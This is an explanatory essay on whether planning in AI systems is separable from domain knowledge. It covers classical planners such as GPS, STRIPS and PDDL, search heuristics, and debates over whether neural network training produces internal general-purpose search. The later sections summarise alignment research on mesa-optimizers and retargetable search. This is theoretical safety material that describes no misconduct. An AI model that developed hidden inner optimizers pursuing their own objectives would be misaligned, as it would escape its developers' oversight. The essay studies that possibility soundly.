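# Is general planning ability separable from domain competence in AI systems?

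## What it means to separate planning from domain competence

Planning means working out a course of action that leads from the present situation to a goal. AI researchers have written programs that plan since the 1950s. Many newer systems also produce plans, although nobody built a planning program into them. Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from. It may be a general capacity that a system can apply to almost any goal, or it may develop separately in each subject, from knowing a great deal about that subject.

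The same question arises about people. The essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, by the AI safety writer johnswentworth (2022), lists jobs that a man called Benito had to do over a couple of years. He had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. He did most of these things only once, and did them decently. johnswentworth takes this as a sign that people have some general problem-solving ability. But Benito's success could also have come from recombining things he already knew, such as how to read a lease, write a polite email and compare prices.

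Most of the present argument concerns neural networks. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next piece of text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward.

### A planning task

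A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. The usual vocabulary comes from Strips, a planning program of 1971, and Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, give the standard account of it. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which consist of a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, action *a* is applicable when all its preconditions are in *s*, and performing it produces the new state

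*s′* = (*s* − delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the task if the first action is applicable in the starting state, each later action is applicable in the state produced by the previous one, and the final state contains every fact in the goal. Checking a plan by stepping through it this way is easier than finding one.

The blocks world is a traditional test domain for planning. It has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, lift it off another block or place it on another block. Picking up a block from the table has three preconditions: the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty. The action deletes those three facts and adds the fact that the hand is holding the block.

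In the three-block problem, a task in this world, block C starts on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. At first the hand can pick up B but not A, because C is on top of it. With the hand empty, three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a computer could list them all. Ten blocks have nearly 59 million, and a planner for larger tasks needs a way to ignore most of the possibilities.

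The definition also applies outside the blocks example, since delivering a parcel and overhauling a turbine both involve states, actions and a goal. General-purpose planning ability is the ability to take a goal, from a wide range of goals and domains, and return a plan that achieves it. This is close to what johnswentworth means by "general-purpose search". The range need not cover everything, because some planning tasks are too hard for any system to solve in a reasonable time.

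### Domain competence

Domain competence is the stock of facts, models, habits and stored solutions that makes a system good at one kind of task. An experienced travel agent has all of these. She knows which airlines fly to Lima and roughly how often the connection in Madrid fails. She books flights before hotels out of habit, and she keeps last year's itinerary to reuse.

Planning ability and domain competence are hard to tell apart from the output alone. If a travel agent has an itinerary on file and a client asks for the same trip, the agent can hand over a correct plan without doing any planning. A new agent might take an afternoon to work out the identical itinerary from timetables.

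Some knowledge also guides planning itself. A heuristic is a rule or estimate used to decide where a search should look first. In an example from johnswentworth, a busy person who wants to buy groceries may look for a free hour in the calendar before thinking about which shop to visit. This heuristic depends on a fact about that person's life, that time is scarcer than shops, but it would work just as well for planning a haircut. Whether it belongs to planning or to domain competence depends partly on how the two are defined. Hendler and colleagues base the distinction on the program's design. A domain-dependent planner uses rules from one application to control its search, while a domain-independent planner has a language and a method that its designers expect to work across a reasonably large variety of applications.

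### Modelling, exploring, acting and having a goal

Besides planning, Benito had to find out what was going on, carry out his decisions, and care enough about the result to keep at it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, similarly divides the work in its benchmark of unfamiliar games into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning together with execution. Players receive no instructions and must discover even what counts as winning. A player who loses may have explored too little, misunderstood the rules, chased the wrong goal or planned badly, and the final score does not distinguish these failures.

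A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what its actions will do. In the three-block problem, the task supplies this model as lists of preconditions and effects. Elsewhere the system has to learn it, and even a flawless planner will fail if its model is false. For example, if somebody has glued C to A and the model doesn't include this, a plan that is correct according to the model will not work.

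Planning also leaves out much of what acting requires. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in *Automated Planning and Acting*, contrast the "know what" of planning with the "know how" of acting. Someone planning to fetch a book from a shelf needs to know where the book is, whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free. Taking it down requires knowing where the fingers will fit and what to do if another reader is in the way. In their view, planning can be necessary for deliberate action but is seldom sufficient, and sometimes it is hardly needed. A hotel guest can deliberate all the way back to his room without having planned the walk, taking the stairs because the lift is elsewhere, then turning round when he remembers that his key is on the breakfast table.

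Experiments on language models show that a failure of execution is easy to mistake for a failure of planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of having made no errors when it answered without written reasoning. Models also made more errors after the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and the strongest one tested,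 GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

A short calculation in the same work explains why long tasks exaggerate small differences. If a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, never corrects a mistake and makes its errors independently, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. The second model would look ten times better at long projects even if both were equally good at planning. Real models break the assumptions, as the planted errors showed, but anyone who uses success on long tasks to measure planning still has to account for differences in per-step accuracy.

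Newer work on agents, meaning language models connected to tools and an environment, suggests the same. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a model first declares what kind of planning it will use, such as a fixed sequence or a search, and software matched to that kind of planning then carries out the plan. This raised success on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a simulated home, to 92%, from 48% with a common design that writes a plan and then acts step by step. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real programs, success rose from 36% to 44%. The models still did not reliably choose the best kind of planning for each task, so better execution did not solve the planning problem.

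Planning skill is also separate from goal-directedness, which is how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. A route finder can plan a journey to any address but has no goal of its own. It is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal without any other change to the system. A guard dog, by contrast, has a firm goal but makes few plans.

### Three senses of separability

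People who ask whether planning is separable from domain competence may be asking about a system's internals, what happens when the system moves to a new field, or how different systems compare, and these questions can have different answers.

Planning could be separable from domain competence in three senses. It may be a *separate part*, an identifiable component that takes input from other components. It may show *transfer across domains*, so that the system can still plan in a domain it does not know. Or planning and domain knowledge may show *independent variation*, so that one system can be strong in planning and weak in knowledge while another is the reverse.

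A system can have a separate planning part without being able to transfer its planning to new domains, or it can transfer without having a separate part. Suppose a company builds a delivery robot for one hospital and keeps the floor plan in one file and the route-finding program in another. To make the route finder faster, the programmers assume that every lift stops at every floor, which is true of that hospital. In a warehouse where the goods lift skips some floors, the robot plans routes that do not exist, even with a correct floor plan. A rival company trains one neural network on thousands of buildings. Its engineers look inside and find nothing they could call a planner, yet the network finds its way around a ship.

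Whether planning and knowledge vary independently depends on which systems one compares. If the first company sells a basic robot and an expensive one, and the expensive one has both a more detailed floor plan and a longer search, planning and knowledge will rise together across its products, even though they are stored in different files. The correlation reflects the company's pricing and reveals little about the robot's design.

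Real systems have the same difficulty. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes Plan-and-Act, a system whose developers trained a planner separately from an executor. They labelled successful runs with plans that could have produced them, then trained the planner on these examples. This recovered much of the shortfall on long web-navigation tasks. The planner is a separate part, but its success on these tasks is no evidence that it could plan in a domain far from the web.

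Ghallab, Nau and Traverso point out that learning can turn complicated deliberation into a low-level routine, so the line between the part of a system that deliberates and the part that executes commands moves with experience. In their more recent textbook (2025), they treat planning, acting and learning as distinct abilities that a designer has to integrate.

How to interpret a failure in a transfer test depends on how much the tester explains about the new domain. If the system receives a full list of actions and their effects, the failure is more likely to come from poor planning, though it may still come from a mistake in carrying out the plan. If the system receives no explanation, it may fail because it never learned how the domain works.

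### Double dissociation

The best-known method for arguing that two abilities are distinct is the double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain injury. In a double dissociation, one patient performs normally on task I but badly on task II, and another shows the reverse. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), gives a classic example from memory research. After surgery, the patient HM could repeat six digits in order, a test of short-term memory, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. HM's case fit the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that everything entered long-term memory through short-term memory, but KF's case did not.

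HM's case alone could not have settled the matter, because when a patient passes one task and fails another, the failed task may simply be harder. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones has not necessarily lost a special system for rare words. Similarly, a language model that answers questions about cooking but cannot plan a banquet may lack a planning ability, or planning a banquet may just require more of the same ability it uses to answer the questions.

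Even two opposite cases can mislead if one compares each system only with itself. The invented scores below, out of 100, show the difference.

| | Planning test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| First comparison: system A | 95 | 70 |
| First comparison: system B | 10 | 40 |
| Second comparison: system A | 95 | 40 |
| Second comparison: system B | 10 | 70 |

In both comparisons A does better at planning than at knowledge, and B does the reverse. But in the first comparison A beats B on both tests. A single quantity, such as the size of the network, could produce those scores if planning fell faster than knowledge as networks got smaller. In the second comparison A is the better planner and B knows more, which no single quantity that helps on both tests can explain. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, make the same point about experiments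 on visual awareness. If one measure rises while another falls, the two cannot both depend on a single source that always pushes them in the same direction.

A crossing pattern is good evidence that two abilities vary independently, but weaker evidence that they depend on separate parts. As Davies explains, two tasks may use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees, so that damage to one component mainly harms the first task and damage to the other mainly harms the second. Two people with blind spots in different places also form a double dissociation, though nobody supposes that each patch of the visual field has its own faculty. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a test in which investigators systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts they knew. It concludes that double dissociations need not reveal the parts of a system,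 and typically will not.

### The main positions

Some researchers regard planning as a general method that can accept any goal once it has a description of the domain, and some of them expect training to produce such a method inside neural networks. Others hold that competence comes mainly from domain knowledge, and that a system that plans well in many fields has learned each of them. A third group proposes an architecture that is the same in every domain but depends on knowledge to produce useful plans.

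## Planning as a general method that accepts any goal

For more than sixty years, programmers have written systems that keep the planner separate from the domain. The planner contains no facts about blocks, robots or logic, so using it in a new domain requires only a new description of that domain. These systems are the strongest evidence for separability because the code that does the planning is visibly in a different file from the domain description.

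### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in symbolic logic. To find a more general method, they studied transcripts of people who talked aloud while working on logic problems. As Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) explain in *In Pursuit of Mind*, a history of Newell's research, these people tended to choose whichever step would best help them get from where they were to the goal. GPS used this strategy, known as means-ends analysis, for every task.

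A program that uses means-ends analysis compares the current state with the goal and finds the most important difference. It then chooses an operator, the GPS term for an action, that reduces this difference. If the operator cannot be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process for that goal. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that reduces it is a flight. But the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become new goals.

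GPS looked up operators in a table that listed which operators reduce which differences. For travel, the table might pair thousands of miles with aeroplanes, a few miles with taxis and a few yards with walking. GPS used the table the same way in every domain, but somebody had to write a new table for each one.

In the version of GPS described in Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), the problem-solving core took up about 4,700 words of memory, a word being the computer's basic unit of storage. The core dealt with objects, operators and differences only in the abstract. Everything about a particular domain belonged to a separate "task environment", which took up about 2,100 words for symbolic logic and about 900 for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. When GPS changed domain, one routine installed the new environment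 and blanked out the old one so that nothing left over could interfere with the new task.

In one of Newell's sample problems, GPS had to turn the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two formulas differ in the order of their halves, in a connective, and in the order of P and Q. Three steps allowed by the rules of logic remove these differences: swapping the halves, rewriting "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and then swapping P and Q. To find such a sequence, GPS created goals to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference, or to apply an operator. Each goal could lead to further goals, forming a tree that the program moved up and down.

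To add a domain, someone had to write a task environment that listed facts, ranked the domain's differences by importance, and included a routine for comparing two objects. About 600 of the 900 words in the task environment for missionaries and cannibals were program code, partly because the boat crossings did not fit the format that Newell and his colleagues had used for the rules of logic. So the core was independent of the domain, but the task environment supplied a good deal of problem-solving advice.

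In their book *GPS* (1969), Ernst and Newell studied how general the program was by applying a revised version to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, symbolic integration, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. GPS solved examples of ten, though mostly simple ones, and special-purpose programs did better at some of the same tasks. The eleventh was the Bridges of Königsberg, a puzzle about crossing every bridge in a city exactly once, which has no solution. The main obstacle was the format for describing tasks. It had to be broad enough to express very different tasks, yet simple enough for the program to detect differences and apply operators, and changes that helped with one requirement often hurt the other. Ernst and Newell had already written about this obstacle in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967).

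### Strips and a shared planning language

STRIPS moved some of this work from the domain description into the planner. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed it for Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes. They took their search strategy from GPS but, as Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, their program did not need a table of differences. If the goal was to have a box in a certain place, the planner looked for actions with that fact on their add lists. Each action's description already stated what the action could achieve, so the planner could work out the links between goals and actions that a GPS user had to write down.

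Fikes and Nilsson also found a simpler way to describe change. An earlier planner, by Cordell Green, expressed the effects of actions as statements in logic, including what each action left alone, such as that a box stays put when the robot drives somewhere else. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a design note written before the program was finished, pointed out that Green's planner might have to prove after every trip that the box had not moved. Their program instead assumed that an action changes only the facts on its lists. This assumption is a kind of knowledge built into the planner, but it applies equally to boxes, blocks and boats.

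In the note, Nilsson and Fikes also accepted that specialised programs can solve many problems without search, a point often used to argue for specialised knowledge. They regarded such programs as further operators, which a general search could chain together to solve harder problems. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) later gave Strips a way to generalise a finished plan and save it as a single "macro action" for reuse, so a general planner could build up its own domain competence.

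By the 1990s, researchers had invented many planning languages. In 1998 a group that included Ghallab and Drew McDermott organised them within a standard syntax, the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Most of the languages within PDDL are based on Strips, according to lecture slides from TU Wien (2024). A user writes two files. The domain file describes the possible actions, and in it the action of picking up a block looks like this:

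```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The problem file gives the starting state and the goal. For the three-block problem, it contains these lines:

```
(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
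```

The user can change the goal for the same blocks by editing the last line, or plan deliveries by giving the same program a different pair of files. The names in the files have no meaning for the planner, which could solve the problem equally well if "pick-up" were replaced with "xq7" throughout.

### The three-block problem solved

A planner may accept problems from any domain and still plan badly. In the three-block problem, C starts on A, and the goals are to put A on B and B on C. From here on, picking up a block and setting it down count as one move. The obvious method is to achieve one goal, then the other, and then restore the first if work on the second undid it.

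| Method | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Both goals together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

If the planner puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, it buries A under two blocks instead of one. The shortest plan uncovers A for the first goal, puts B on C to achieve the second, and then returns to the first by putting A on B.

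Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who wrote an early planner named Hacker. The fault is not specific to blocks, since a decorator who lays the carpet before painting the ceiling makes the same mistake. *An Analysis of Conjunctive-Goal Planning* (Joslin, 1986) developed a formal theory of how goals interact in planners of this family.

The remedies were general too. Noah, a planner of 1975, searched through partly finished plans instead of states of the world. According to Hendler and colleagues, it left the order of steps open until some interaction forced a choice. In the three-block problem, such a planner can plan to put A on B and B on C without setting the order. When it detects that A would get in the way of moving B, it puts B's move earlier. It needs no rule about blocks, because it can detect the conflict from the preconditions and delete lists.

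### How a planner finds its own heuristic

Other planners kept searching through states and looked for better ways to choose among them. The best-known search method of this kind is A*, which Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed during the Shakey project and published in 1968. For each state *s* that it reaches, A* calculates

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*),

where *g*(*s*) is the number of actions taken so far and *h*(*s*) is a heuristic estimate of how many remain. It always continues from the state with the lowest *f*. If *h* never overestimates, the first plan that A* returns is as short as any. When actions have different costs, *g* and *h* count cost instead.

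A* contains no facts about any domain, so the guidance has to come from the heuristic estimate *h*. At first, a person had to invent this estimate. Hendler and colleagues report that the approach proved disappointing because good heuristics were hard to design and the number of states usually grew exponentially.

Planners later learned to do without the human inventor. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, explains the method as an application of an old idea, which is to solve a simpler version of a problem and use the solution as a guide to the original. For planning, the most useful simplification is to erase every delete list. This is the delete relaxation. Performing an action *a* in state *s* now produces

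*s′* = *s* ∪ add(*a*),

so facts accumulate and no action undoes anything. In the relaxed blocks world, a block can be in two places at once, and a block that was ever clear stays clear.

Finding a plan is much easier in this world. The planner starts with the facts that hold in *s* and adds the effects of every applicable action. The new facts make more actions applicable, and the planner adds their effects too, until every goal fact has appeared. It then works backwards from the goal and keeps only the actions it needs. The number of actions it keeps is *h*(*s*), which takes little time to compute even for large tasks.

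In the three-block problem, the shortest relaxed plan has three moves, as does the shortest real plan. But the relaxed plan can put C on the table, then A onto B, then B onto C. In the real problem, the last move fails because A is on B. The relaxation permits it because placing A on B no longer removes the fact that B is clear.

Even though the relaxation ignores the very interaction that makes the problem awkward, it still guides the search well. Three first moves are possible:

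| First move | Moves in shortest relaxed plan afterwards | Moves really needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C to table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

After one move, *f* is 3 for the first option and 4 for each of the others, so A* continues from the state with C on the table. From there, moving B onto C is the only move that reduces the estimate to 1, and moving A onto B completes the plan. The planner computed these estimates from the same action descriptions that define the task, without any advice about stacking.

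The shortest relaxed plan can never be longer than the shortest real one, since any real plan also works when nothing is undone. But finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, so many planners use one they can find quickly, which gives up A*'s guarantee. The estimate also depends on how the author writes the description. With the four separate hand actions, the real plan has six actions and the relaxed plan has five, because in the relaxed world the hand still counts as empty while it holds C and never needs to put C down.

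Geffner shows that the same kind of planner can also solve tasks that hardly look like planning. One is inferring where somebody is going from their steps so far. For each possible destination, the planner finds the best plan that includes the observed steps and the best plan that does not. If the plan without those steps is much better, that destination is a poor explanation of them. In another task, an agent must find gold on a grid without knowing where the gold, the pits and a monster are. Translating the problem lets the planner treat each observation as if it will turn out favourably. The agent follows the resulting plan until an observation contradicts it, then plans again using the new information. Planning this way solves such puzzles quickly on 15-by-15 grids, but does not always succeed in harder games such as Minesweeper.

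### How hard planning can be

The main theoretical objection to a general planner comes from computational complexity theory. In the early 1990s, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists for tasks written in the Strips style is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve all cases of such a problem in polynomial time.

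Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require an extremely long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take 7 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, although the description is only slightly longer. Geffner notes that planning becomes NP-complete when there is a fixed limit on the number of steps. It is still hard in the worst case, but a computer can check a proposed plan quickly.

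Bylander's theorem rules out a planner that is fast on every possible task, but not one that is separate from its domain knowledge. The same limit applies to a specialist or a trained network that faces the full range of tasks. The theorem also gives little information about any particular domain. In the blocks world, anyone can find a plan by putting every block on the table and building the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, according to a proof that Hendler and colleagues cite.

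Defenders of domain knowledge can answer that putting everything on the table is a trick that a specialist knows and a general planner does not. Geffner replies that a general planner has to find and use the structure of each task it receives, so that it runs nearly as fast as a program written for the domain. Delete relaxation does this in the three-block problem, where it identifies moving C to the table as the best first move without any rule about tables. Planning competitions have tested such methods on hundreds of problems, and Geffner reports that planners tend to work well even on large ones. But planners with hand-written advice about one domain can still be much faster, so general heuristics recover only part of what a specialist knows.

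### Who writes the description

Planners achieved this generality by accepting only problems stated in a specified form. Geffner recounts that the AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail in situations their programmers had not anticipated. Some researchers responded by restricting each program to a domain small enough that they could write down everything relevant. Others tried to write down all of common sense, in a project called Cyc. From the 1980s, many turned from ill-defined problems to algorithms for precisely defined classes of mathematical task. A planner of this kind can attempt any task in its class without training, but only once someone has expressed the task in the required form.

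Within that limit, these programs meet all three tests of separability. The planner is built as a separate part, and it can work in an unfamiliar domain as soon as it receives a description of it. Planning and knowledge also vary independently, since a user can give a strong planner a poor description or a weak planner an excellent one. This proves that a system can have a separate general planner, but it is no evidence that brains or trained networks have one, because people deliberately designed these programs with the two parts separate.

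Geffner doubts that learning produces the same generality. He argues that a network can learn a good heuristic for the states of a single problem, but not one that is valid for all problems. Learners, in his view, can handle a new problem only after experience with related ones. His main examples in 2018 were networks trained on games such as chess and Go. The claim leaves open how closely related the earlier problems must be.

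The description also contains more of the intelligence than it appears to. Strips relied on the assumptions that only the planned actions change the world, that they happen one at a time, and that each is instantaneous. A person had to judge whether a robot's world fit these assumptions closely enough for the plans to be useful. GPS likewise needed a programmer to formulate each problem, which included deciding which operators and which aspects of the situation to include. Laird and Rosenbloom describe this decision as a key insight in solving any problem, and GPS never addressed it directly.

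Newell and Simon closely studied a puzzle in which each letter of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT represents a different digit and D is 5. If the description contains only letters and digits, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine letters. If it also includes the carries between columns and whether each number is odd or even, a solver can deduce several digits directly. The last column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column adds L to itself plus 1, so R is odd. Further left, O + E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9, and it is 9 because T is already 0. The first column adds G to 5 to give R, so R is an odd digit greater than 5, and 7 is the only one left. The person who chose to include carries and parity eliminated most of the search before it began.

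## Why training might produce a general planner

The programmers of GPS and Strips separated the planner from the domain on purpose. Nobody does this for a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network performs well. The usual process, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. Some researchers expect this process to produce a general planner anyway, because a planner would be a compact way to perform well on many different tasks.

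### One procedure in place of many answers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give the best-known version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer searched for a way to do that. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer.

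Their compactness argument assumes that training tends to favour simple solutions. Suppose a network has to output a path through one very long maze. It could store every turn, which would take a million bits if the route passes a million junctions with two choices at each. A procedure for solving any maze might take a few thousand bits, however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on only one maze could learn to solve them all.

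Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied environments favour search, and they offer a simple model. Suppose an environment contains *N* situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It can use these bits to tune the network's responses, but then it has to divide them among all *N* situations. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits building a search procedure that supplies *x* bits of its own in whichever situation the network meets. The total for each situation is

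(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*,

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest. For example, let *P* be 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 20 bits to build.

| | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with everything spent on search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 situations | 100 | 50 |
| 100 situations | 10 | 50 |

Tuned responses do better in the simple environment and search does better in the varied one. But this result holds only if the number of bits needed to build the search stays the same as *N* grows. Hubinger and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they accept that the number will vary somewhat. That is very close to assuming that planning is separable from domain competence. If a search instead needs its own knowledge of each situation, at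 2 bits for every bit it supplies there, then building it takes 2*xN* bits, the total becomes *P*/*N* − *x*, and search never does better than tuned responses, however varied the environment.

The same work lists several reasons why training might not produce search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. A limit on running time favors working out useful rules in advance, during training. Gradient descent generally needs a path along which performance keeps improving, and half a search procedure may be useless. DNA specifies the brain only indirectly, which gave evolution a reason to compress the brain's design, but gradient descent sets each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

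### A search that can change its target

johnswentworth adds a reason why training would favour compact solutions. If a behaviour needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can vary freely without disturbing it. More settings of the weights then produce that behaviour, so training is more likely to find one of them.

The essay also argues that training should favour a search that can change its target, because parts of a planning problem are often planning problems themselves. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A route finder that can change its destination can handle the whole journey and each leg, while one that can only find routes to Seattle would need a separate procedure for legs that end elsewhere. Even a network trained towards a single final goal could therefore benefit from a search that accepts other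 goals.

This leads to a prediction about the internal structure of networks. *Searching for Search* (2022), by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a general-purpose search has to receive its target as an input, so it might be possible to find the search and the machinery that supplies its target as distinct modules. Planning would then be a separate part of the network. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), another essay by johnswentworth, expected the prediction to fail for the systems that matter, because the commenter thought it too specific a claim about the structure of intelligence, given how little anyone knows about it.

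Some of the disagreement comes from the word "search". Many critics pictured what johnswentworth calls "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones. People rarely plan this way. In johnswentworth's example, a busy person finds a free hour for groceries, chooses a shop near where they will be then, and then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, which favours the end of the day. The essay therefore defines general-purpose search as taking in a goal and returning a plan, by any method.

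Oliver Sourbut, in a reply to johnswentworth, objected that this definition is too broad. It seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that can find the line that best fits a set of data points. The calculation works for any suitable data without comparing candidate lines. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that evaluate proposals, such as considering matrix inversion and judging whether it will work on the problem at hand.

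A network could satisfy the broad definition by having a separate, good method for each of many kinds of problem. Success with a wide range of goals would therefore not confirm the compactness argument, which predicts that the network reuses a single procedure.

### Where the heuristics come from

An efficient search needs heuristics, and many heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance to the destination helps a driver choose a road but doesn't help someone moderate an online debate. If every kind of problem needed its own heuristics, a network would have to store many of them, and a general planner would lose much of its advantage in compactness. johnswentworth suggests two ways to avoid this problem.

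A network could learn a general method for generating heuristics, such as relaxing a problem by ignoring some of its constraints. Delete relaxation does this in formal planning. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit. But Leon Lang, in another reply to the essay, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. A planner that reads PDDL can erase the delete lists because the format labels them, but someone organising an office move has to judge which constraints to ignore, and that judgement may depend on knowing a lot about offices.

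Alternatively, a network could reuse one set of heuristics for many goals in the same environment. According to johnswentworth, this works because heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, as with a busy person's habit of checking the calendar first. *Searching for Search* gives the example of long journeys, most of which involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

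Reuse of this kind is weaker than transfer across domains, because it would help a network pursue new goals only in a world it knows. If the busy person retires with plenty of time and little money, looking for a free hour first will no longer narrow the options much, and starting with prices would work better. A method for generating heuristics could carry over to these new circumstances if the planner had an accurate model of them. Since johnswentworth expects a trained system to use either reusable heuristics or a method for generating them, the argument does not establish that the system could plan in an unfamiliar domain. Nathan Helm-Burger, who agreed with the essay, proposed testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics or only reuses a few old ones.

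Thane Ruthenis gave a more direct reason to expect transfer. Agents in the real world often meet situations unlike any they have faced before, so they cannot have memorised the right response. Where failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new response survive, whether or not compactness also favours them. johnswentworth agreed that the essay had missed this point. Ruthenis compared this selection pressure to training models without repeating examples, and added that it would be far stronger on agents that had to thrive in entirely new environments. Ruthenis suspects human intelligence arose this way.

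Training a network on new situations has different effects from training it on new environments. A developer who generates a new maze for every training run prevents the network from memorising routes, but this training doesn't reward learning to plan a banquet. Ruthenis's argument supports transfer only to the extent that training includes domains different enough to make domain-specific methods fail.

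### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov's main objection, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), is that a short program can be extremely slow. He gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is very easy to describe, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often accept slower programs to keep their code short, because their own time is valuable. A network, however, has a fixed amount of computation for each output. In Vendrov's illustration, it can perform 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search would use computation that the network could otherwise use to run well-tuned responses, so training may produce a loose collection of heuristics instead of search.

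Vendrov used "search" to mean a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best, so the objection is strongest against babble and prune. Vendrov also allowed that training might produce search in domains with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. Vendrov then conceded more in a reply to johnswentworth, writing that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect networks to learn something like A*, and that the essay had moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting this despite the computation it requires.

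Vendrov accepted the argument from subproblems only for recurrent networks, which pass their results back through the same weights. Most language models are transformers, which pass information once through a stack of layers to produce each piece of text. *Searching for Search* explains that each layer has its own weights, so a network that uses a subroutine five times in one pass needs five copies of it. A reusable search procedure therefore saves much less space in a transformer than in a recurrent network.

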